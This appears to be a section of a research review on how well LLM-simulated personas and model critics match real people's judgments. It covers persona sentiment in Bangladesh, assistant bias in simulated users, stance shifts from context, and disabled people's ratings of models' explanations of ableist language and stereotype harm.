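Personas can also be more cheerful than the people they imitate. Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) tested this in Bangladesh in *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*. They chose Bangladesh because models have relatively little training text in Bengali. Seven models, including GPT-5, played eight personas defined by gender, religion or political party. The models, and people who identified with each persona, answered questions about politics, religion and women's roles.

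The team scored the answers using a dictionary that rates words for happiness from 1 to 9. The personas' answers averaged 5.99 and the people's averaged 5.60. The personas used words such as "harmony", "freedom" and "support" more often than the people did, and words such as "violence", "corruption" and "criticism" less often. Annotators also judged that people had answered fully about 87% of the time, compared with 61.7% for GPT-5, the highest-scoring model.

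The sentiment scores are only suggestive, partly because the set of questions was small. Dictionary scoring also ignores how a speaker uses a word, so "rights" and "freedom" count as positive even though people often use them to complain. The lower frequency of words like "violence" and "corruption" is more worrying for critique, because a persona that avoids them may leave out the most serious part of an objection.

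Research on simulated users, which developers use to test chatbots without recruiting people, suggests a reason for this mildness. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies the tendency of a model playing a user to stay as cooperative and focused on the task as an assistant. Earlier researchers suggested that this assistant bias comes from training models to be helpful, and that a role-playing prompt doesn't override it.

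Jeong and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model. They had it reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's perspective and once from the assistant's, and calculated the average difference in its internal activity. This difference is a direction from assistant to user, and it points away from most of the assistant-like traits they examined, most strongly from being accommodating, rational and cooperative. Steering the model, which means adding some of this difference to its activity as it writes, makes it behave more like a user.

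The table compares real students with simulated ones in online maths tutoring. It shows the percentage of messages that contained each behaviour.

| Source of messages | Doubt | Misunderstanding | Mistake | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 33.7% | 21.5% | 9.7% | 37.1% |
| Simulated students | 39.4% | 3.6% | 12.7% | 75.1% |
| Simulated students with strong steering | 57.2% | 18.9% | 24.7% | 73.2% |

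Without steering, the simulated students asked for clarification twice as often as real ones but rarely misunderstood anything. Steering brought misunderstandings close to the real rate but greatly exaggerated doubts and mistakes. Strong steering also made the simulations reflect individual students' profiles less clearly. Adding a profile of the real student to the prompt raised similarity to the student's own messages from 2.57 to 3.43 on a scale of 1 to 5, whereas steering a model without a profile raised it only from 2.61 to 2.73.

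The study covers people who use an assistant, so applying its findings to people affected by the assistant's answers is an extrapolation. The same bias could plausibly lead a simulated refugee to ask the landlord which documents he would like, when a real refugee might see the three-year requirement and not apply. The revising model would then treat a rule that excludes her as one that needs clearer instructions.

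A prompt that requires an objection partly corrects for this, since even a cooperative persona has to name a problem. But the persona may still present a serious problem as a minor one, which matters if the system ranks objections by severity. Fulay and Roy told their personas not to be overly polite, but steering results suggest that such corrections can go too far. Asking what the person would do next, with giving up as one option, may be safer than asking how strongly she objects.

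### How context changes a persona's stance

A persona's objection can also depend on details that shouldn't change it. Li and colleagues varied how much they told the models about each person. When the prompts gave only sex, race and education, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B most often answered that a woman should always be able to choose an abortion. Adding religion changed the most common answer to allowing abortion by law only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger.

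Because the team weighted the personas to match the survey population, adding religion to the prompts should change individual answers but not the group's overall opinions. A developer who adds religion to a refugee persona's prompt to make it more realistic may therefore change the persona's objections for reasons unrelated to renting a flat.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) instead varied the conversation around a persona in *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*. They had a language model read 1,821 Reddit discussions about three families of AI models and predict whether a particular user's stance would be negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1). They then rewrote the last message from another user and repeated the prediction.

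When GPT-5.2 made the predictions, rewording the message lowered the average by only 0.007. Adding arguments in favour of the AI model raised it by 0.080, and replacing the message with a meme raised it by 0.088. Zhang and colleagues also report these increases as 44.8% and 49.3%, percentages that are large because the original average was only 0.179. An increase of 0.080 is equivalent to eight users in every 100 becoming one step more positive while the rest stay the same. The pattern was similar in another 1,200 discussions on topics such as nuclear energy and the keto diet.

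These results are fairly reassuring about rewording, although an average near zero could hide changes in both directions. The effect of added arguments is harder to judge because real people sometimes change their minds when they hear a good argument, and the team did not measure whether these users would have. The predictions were also imperfect to begin with, agreeing with the stance that a model read from the user's actual next message only 78% of the time.

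In stakeholder critique, the persona's context includes the draft. A chatbot's draft for the landlord might justify a rule requiring local references by explaining that they protect tenants as well as owners. That argument could make a simulated refugee more favourable to the rule without helping her meet it. A developer could check for this by running the persona once with the rule alone and once with the rule and its justification. If an objection disappears in the second run, the revising model should still receive it unless the justification solves the problem.

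## Ableist language judged by models and by disabled people

Ableism is discrimination or prejudice against disabled people, and much of it sounds friendly. Someone who compliments a blind woman on her clothes may mean well but still imply that he expected her to dress badly. Such remarks are a good test of model-written critique because outsiders often miss the problem, and disabled people can say whether the model has understood it.

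Two studies asked disabled people to judge models' comments on ableist language, and their results seem to conflict. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2025) reports that disabled participants found models' explanations of ableism generic, clinical and judgmental. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) found that disabled participants agreed with a model's comments as often as with a version drawn from other disabled people's comments, and that more of them preferred the model's.

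### Ratings of 200 comments

Phutane and colleagues collected 200 comments, mostly from Twitter and Reddit. They classed 25 as not ableist, 62 as explicitly ableist (such as slurs and threats) and 113 as implicitly ableist (such as patronising compliments). Then 130 disabled people and 60 non-disabled people each rated up to ten comments for toxicity and ableism on a scale from 1 to 10. Another 40 disabled people judged the models' explanations.

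Of the 170 disabled participants, 58% reported psychological conditions, 38% mobility impairments, 32% blindness or low vision, 27% autism, 21% learning disabilities and 15% deafness or hearing loss. More than half reported several disabilities.

The table shows average ratings. The last column is for the 25 comments that the team classed as not ableist.

| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
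|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

GPT-4, Gemini and Claude rated the ableist comments significantly less toxic than disabled people did, while Llama's ratings did not differ significantly. Three commercial toxicity filters gave much lower ratings, with averages between 3.34 and 4.03. Some of the widest gaps were on comments phrased as compliments. Disabled raters gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" an average toxicity rating of 9.67, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. Only about six or seven disabled people rated each comment, so the figures for single comments are rough.

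All the models except Gemini recognised the ableism and rated it higher on average than disabled people did, but they gave lower ratings for toxicity than for ableism. Claude's average was 8.23 for ableism and 6.50 for toxicity, whereas disabled people's averages for the two were nearly the same. A developer who asks only whether an answer is toxic may therefore get a milder rating than one who asks whether it is ableist. This gives some support to critique that names a particular group's concerns.

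Asking models about ableism can also cause false alarms. One comment explained that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled raters gave the comment 1.33 for ableism, but Claude gave it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. An assistant that acted on the models' ratings would suppress advice from the people it was supposed to protect.

### Why the explanations seemed cold

The most common complaints were about vagueness, mistakes and tone. One comment claimed that someone with dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers, would fail in science. GPT-4's explanation was that the comment discouraged the person and reinforced stereotypes. A disabled participant pointed out that many people with dyscalculia succeed in science, and that the comment ignored the support that could help. Another commenter denied that blind people could have light-sensitive migraines. Claude's explanation was that this was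 a misunderstanding of disability, while a disabled participant explained that many legally blind people have some sight.

Some of the models' explanations added claims that weren't in the comments. Gemini, for example, interpreted an intrusive question about someone's reproductive system as suggesting that disabled people can't have sex, and participants objected to that inference. Llama often described a comment as "potentially condescending", which annoyed participants who thought it was plainly condescending.

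The models also condemned comments readily. Gemini called a prayer for someone's wheelchair to disappear "extremely malicious", while a disabled participant thought that people who say this may not understand why someone needs a wheelchair permanently. Participants wanted explanations that would teach the commenter, and suggested warmer language and personal anecdotes.

The prompt probably contributed to the tone. It described the model as a system for identifying harmful speech and set no limit on how "candid, blunt, and elaborate" its answers could be. Length doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because participants had no clear favourite among the models even though GPT-4's explanations averaged 12 words and Gemini's averaged 33, close to the 35-word average for disabled people's own explanations.

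For simulated critique, the vagueness matters more than the coldness. A model can use a cold objection to revise a draft, but it can't do much if told only that the draft "perpetuates stigma". The participant who mentioned support for people with dyscalculia named something a model could add.

### One sentence about coffee

Smith and colleagues asked for corrections as well as explanations. They had GPT-4o write seven short stories, each about someone with a different kind of disability doing a job or completing a task. Three people with the relevant disability checked each draft, and the team generated new drafts until at least two of the three saw ableism in one.

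Then 110 disabled people each annotated the story about their own group, with 15 to 18 people per story. For any sentence they thought might be ableist, they copied the words at fault (identification), said what was wrong with them (explanation) and rewrote the sentence (correction).

In one story, Emily, who is blind, makes her morning coffee. As the smell fills the room, she feels "a sense of accomplishment".

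- **Identification:** The words at fault are "a sense of accomplishment".
- **Explanation:** Making coffee is an ordinary task. Presenting it as an achievement implies that people should expect little of a blind woman. Participants who objected mentioned excessive praise, infantilisation and low expectations.
- **Correction:** Smith and colleagues suggest replacing the accomplishment with calm, anticipation or preparedness. The sentence could say that Emily felt calm as the smell of coffee filled the room.

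The correction works because the story doesn't depend on Emily's pride. The comment "It's so inspiring that you can make your own coffee," from Phutane and colleagues' collection, is much harder to fix. As Smith and colleagues point out, a rewrite that keeps the compliment tends to keep the assumption behind it. Even if a critique explained the harm perfectly, the revising model might have little to do except delete the comment.

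The annotators also commented on each story as a whole, because correcting one phrase wouldn't fix a story like Emily's, which ends by calling her routine "a testament to her independence and adaptability".

Only 33% of participants in the second part of the study considered the coffee sentence ableist. If that percentage covers only the 15 or so who read Emily's story, it represents about five people. The others may have thought that anyone can enjoy a good cup of coffee. Since the correction takes almost no effort, a developer could reasonably make it for the minority's sake. But a single simulated blind reader would either object or not, so the developer wouldn't learn that blind people disagree about the sentence.

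### Agreement and preference

Smith and colleagues merged people's annotations of each story into one before comparing them with GPT-4o's. They kept any phrase that at least two people had flagged for a similar reason. GPT-4o drafted summaries of the people's explanations and corrections, so it helped to write the "human" annotation. The researchers edited these summaries against the originals, keeping the annotators' wording where they could.

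GPT-4o also annotated each story itself. New disabled raters scored both annotations of the story about their own group, in random order, and believed that both came from an AI. The paper gives the number of raters as 106, 108 and 110 in different places, but its preference percentages fit 107.

Participants agreed with the human annotation and GPT-4o's equally often, 72.3% of the time on average across the three tasks. No single task showed a significant difference (p = 0.14 for identification, 0.96 for explanation and 0.45 for correction). The human annotation scored slightly higher on identification for six of the seven stories, and GPT-4o's scored higher on correction for six of the seven. The two scored about the same on explanation. If they were equally good at a task, one of them would still lead on at least six of seven stories by chance about one time in eight, so these patterns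 are only suggestive.

When asked to name a favourite annotation, 47 of the 107 participants (43.9%) chose GPT-4o's, 25 (23.4%) chose the human one and 35 (32.7%) had no preference. Among the 72 who had a preference, 65% chose the model's. A split at least that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time if they had chosen at random, so the preference is probably real, though most participants did not choose the model's annotation.

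Those who liked GPT-4o's version found it concise, consistent and easy to read, and said its corrections preserved what the writer meant. Some found it sterile or thought it changed too much. One participant objected that removing a mention of Deafness weakened a character's story.

Participants valued the human version for its emotional depth, attention to disability culture and grounding in lived experience. It also rewrote scenes more boldly. In one story, impressed colleagues gather to learn from an autistic software developer's approach. The human correction has her offer to teach them, which presents her as a colleague rather than a marvel. But participants found the human version wordy, and some of its corrections didn't match its explanations.

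Those faults may come partly from the merging. One person's explanation and another's correction can each make sense but not fit together, and the researchers resolved disagreements by including more. GPT-4o wrote each annotation as a single piece, so the result doesn't show how GPT-4o would compare with one disabled person writing alone.

Agreement and preference also measure different things. Participants rated agreement only for what an annotation had flagged, so the score doesn't reflect what the annotation missed. Suppose a reader agrees with three of the four flags in one annotation and six of the eight in another. Both score 75%, but the second has twice as many flags the reader agrees with. A reader comparing the two might prefer the second for that reason, or the first because it is shorter and easier to read.

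For stakeholder critique, agreement is the more useful of the two measures because it shows whether members of a group endorse the objections. A preference for clear formatting matters if a landlord will read the critique, but much less if only another model will. Neither measure shows which objections the model misses. To find them, researchers would have to collect a group's objections first and count how many the model also raises. Smith and colleagues don't report such a count, though their 276 original annotations would allow one.

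### How both results can hold

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the outcome.

| | Phutane and colleagues | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Comments, most from social media | Short stories by GPT-4o |
| Models tested | GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o |
| Task | Rate each comment and explain the rating | Identify, explain and correct |
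| Human explanations | Often personal and emotional | Impersonal, short and then merged |
| What participants judged | Models' explanations, alone or in pairs | A human annotation and a model's |
| Main measures | Ratings of harm, and written criticism of explanations | Agreement and overall preference |

No participant in the 2025 study chose between a person's explanation and a model's. Participants could have found the models cold and still preferred their explanations to a merged text like the one Smith and colleagues used.

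The instructions for the human annotators probably matter most. Smith and colleagues asked them to write in an objective tone "like a spell checker would", in fewer than 300 characters, and without the first person or personal anecdotes. These rules made the annotations easier to combine but removed much of what Phutane and colleagues' participants said the models lacked. Readers preferred the model's annotations to those of people who had to write in the style models produce most easily.

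The choice of stories may also have helped GPT-4o. The team checked drafts against published guides to inclusive language and, where a story fell short, added points from those guides to the prompt. The stories therefore contain kinds of ableism that advocates have described in print, and those descriptions are likely to be in a model's training data. The stories are a weaker test of problems that only disabled people know about.

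All participants in both parts also had at least a bachelor's degree and some training in diversity or disability issues. They may share a vocabulary with the guides, and so with the model. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the participants don't represent disabled people in general.

The use of GPT-4o as both writer and critic shows that a model can write an ableist story and then find faults in it that disabled readers accept. Pang and colleagues argue for MATRIX that a model needs a prompt to use what it has learned. GPT-4o also needed one, but a plain request to look for ableism was enough, without a scene or a character.

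### Knowledge without role-play

Neither study used a persona prompt. Phutane and colleagues told the models to act as moderation systems, and Smith and colleagues say they weren't studying how a model would simulate a disabled person. The results show which of a group's concerns models can identify when asked directly, not how well a model would speak as a member of that group. They are therefore compatible with the finding that personas with impaired vision often sound like imitations by sighted people.

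In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) used personas. They had small open models rewrite sentences from Reddit, once as an autistic person addressing autistic people and once as a non-autistic person addressing other non-autistic people. The autistic versions kept slightly less of the original wording, but both versions stayed equally close to the original meaning. More strikingly, several models barely did the task. Mistral NeMo produced an empty heading for the autistic persona and a normal paraphrase for the other. We can infer little from such failures about how a larger model would play an autistic person.

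The team also compared models' reasoning with that of two autistic annotators on 15 sentences. One sentence asked whether "autism speak" was good in the past. The annotators recognised a sincere question about Autism Speaks, an American charity that many autistic people criticise, while Mistral NeMo thought it was about how autistic people talk. DeepSeek-R1 14B, another open model, labelled an autistic person's funny story about their mother as ableist. The sample is too small to generalise from, but these examples show how a critic who lacks a community's background knowledge can object to the wrong thing.

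That knowledge can also depend on language. Phutane and Vashistha (2025), in *Disability Across Cultures*, translated a set of ableist comments into Hindi and tested four American and four Indian models. All eight tolerated ableism more in Hindi than in English, and all explained it in Western terms. A simulated critique may therefore be weaker in Hindi than in English, even from a model built in India.

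A fairer test of role-play would be to give one model the same comments with and without a disabled persona, then have disabled people judge both sets of explanations. The persona might add the warmth and anecdotes that participants asked for, but the anecdotes would be invented.

### Harm ratings beyond disability

In *StereoTales*, a much larger comparison covering stereotypes about many groups, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write roughly 650,000 stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one characteristic of the main character, such as religion or income, and the team looked for other characteristics that appeared with it unusually often. For example, 12 of the 23 models associated Jewish characters with financial jobs.

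This produced 1,580 associations. The models and a panel of 247 people in the UK rated each one from 1 to 5 on how much it reinforced a harmful stereotype. The average human and model ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62 and a Pearson correlation of 0.64.

That correlation is stronger than it looks, because the human averages are noisy. Each comes from about eight ratings with a typical spread of 1.00 point, so its standard error is about 1.00/√7.9 = 0.36. The averages have a standard deviation of 0.59 across associations, so noise accounts for roughly 36% of their variance. Even a model that predicted every true average exactly would reach a correlation of only about √0.64, or 0.8, with the observed averages.

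Models gave lower harm ratings than people did to stereotypes about age, marital status, politics, education, urban or rural location, employment, income, religion and immigration status, with average gaps of 0.13 to 0.31 points. For gender stereotypes, the models' ratings were 0.12 points higher than people's. Le Jeune and colleagues point out that gender has long been a focus of fairness research and safety training, which may explain why models are more cautious about it.

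Differences between human and model ratings extend beyond disability, but they are fairly small and go in both directions. The largest gap, 0.31 points, is about 8% of the range of the 1-to-5 scale. In the 2025 ableism study, GPT-4's gap in toxicity ratings was about 9% of the range of a 1-to-10 scale, and Gemini's was about 19%. The comparison is rough because one study asked about comments aimed at a person and the other about pairs of characteristics.

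Disability was one of the 19 characteristics in the stories, but Le Jeune and colleagues don't report a significant gap for it. Their panel came from the general public, so this doesn't contradict the ableism study. Non-disabled people in the ableism study rated ableist comments about a point less toxic than disabled people did, so a general panel could agree with a model about disability while disabled people disagreed with both. The same may be true of immigrants or religious minorities. The reported gaps are between models and a mostly White British panel, and the people a stereotype describes might rate it quite differently.

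The pattern is still a concern for a model that criticises its own drafts. Education, employment and income were among the characteristics that produced the most harmful associations in the stories and among those whose harm the models underrated. In the landlord's case, a model that treats a low income or recent immigration as a sign of an unreliable tenant might also rate that assumption as fairly harmless when it reviews its draft.

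Using another company's model as the critic may not help much. Some companies' models gave lower ratings overall, but after Le Jeune and colleagues adjusted for that, nearly all the models underrated the same kinds of stereotype. The models' ratings also agreed with each other more than people's did, and only 1.7% of them were the top rating of 5, compared with 5.2% for people. A developer who polled several models about the landlord's rule could therefore get a consistent answer that was too mild, and would need to ask tenants to find out.
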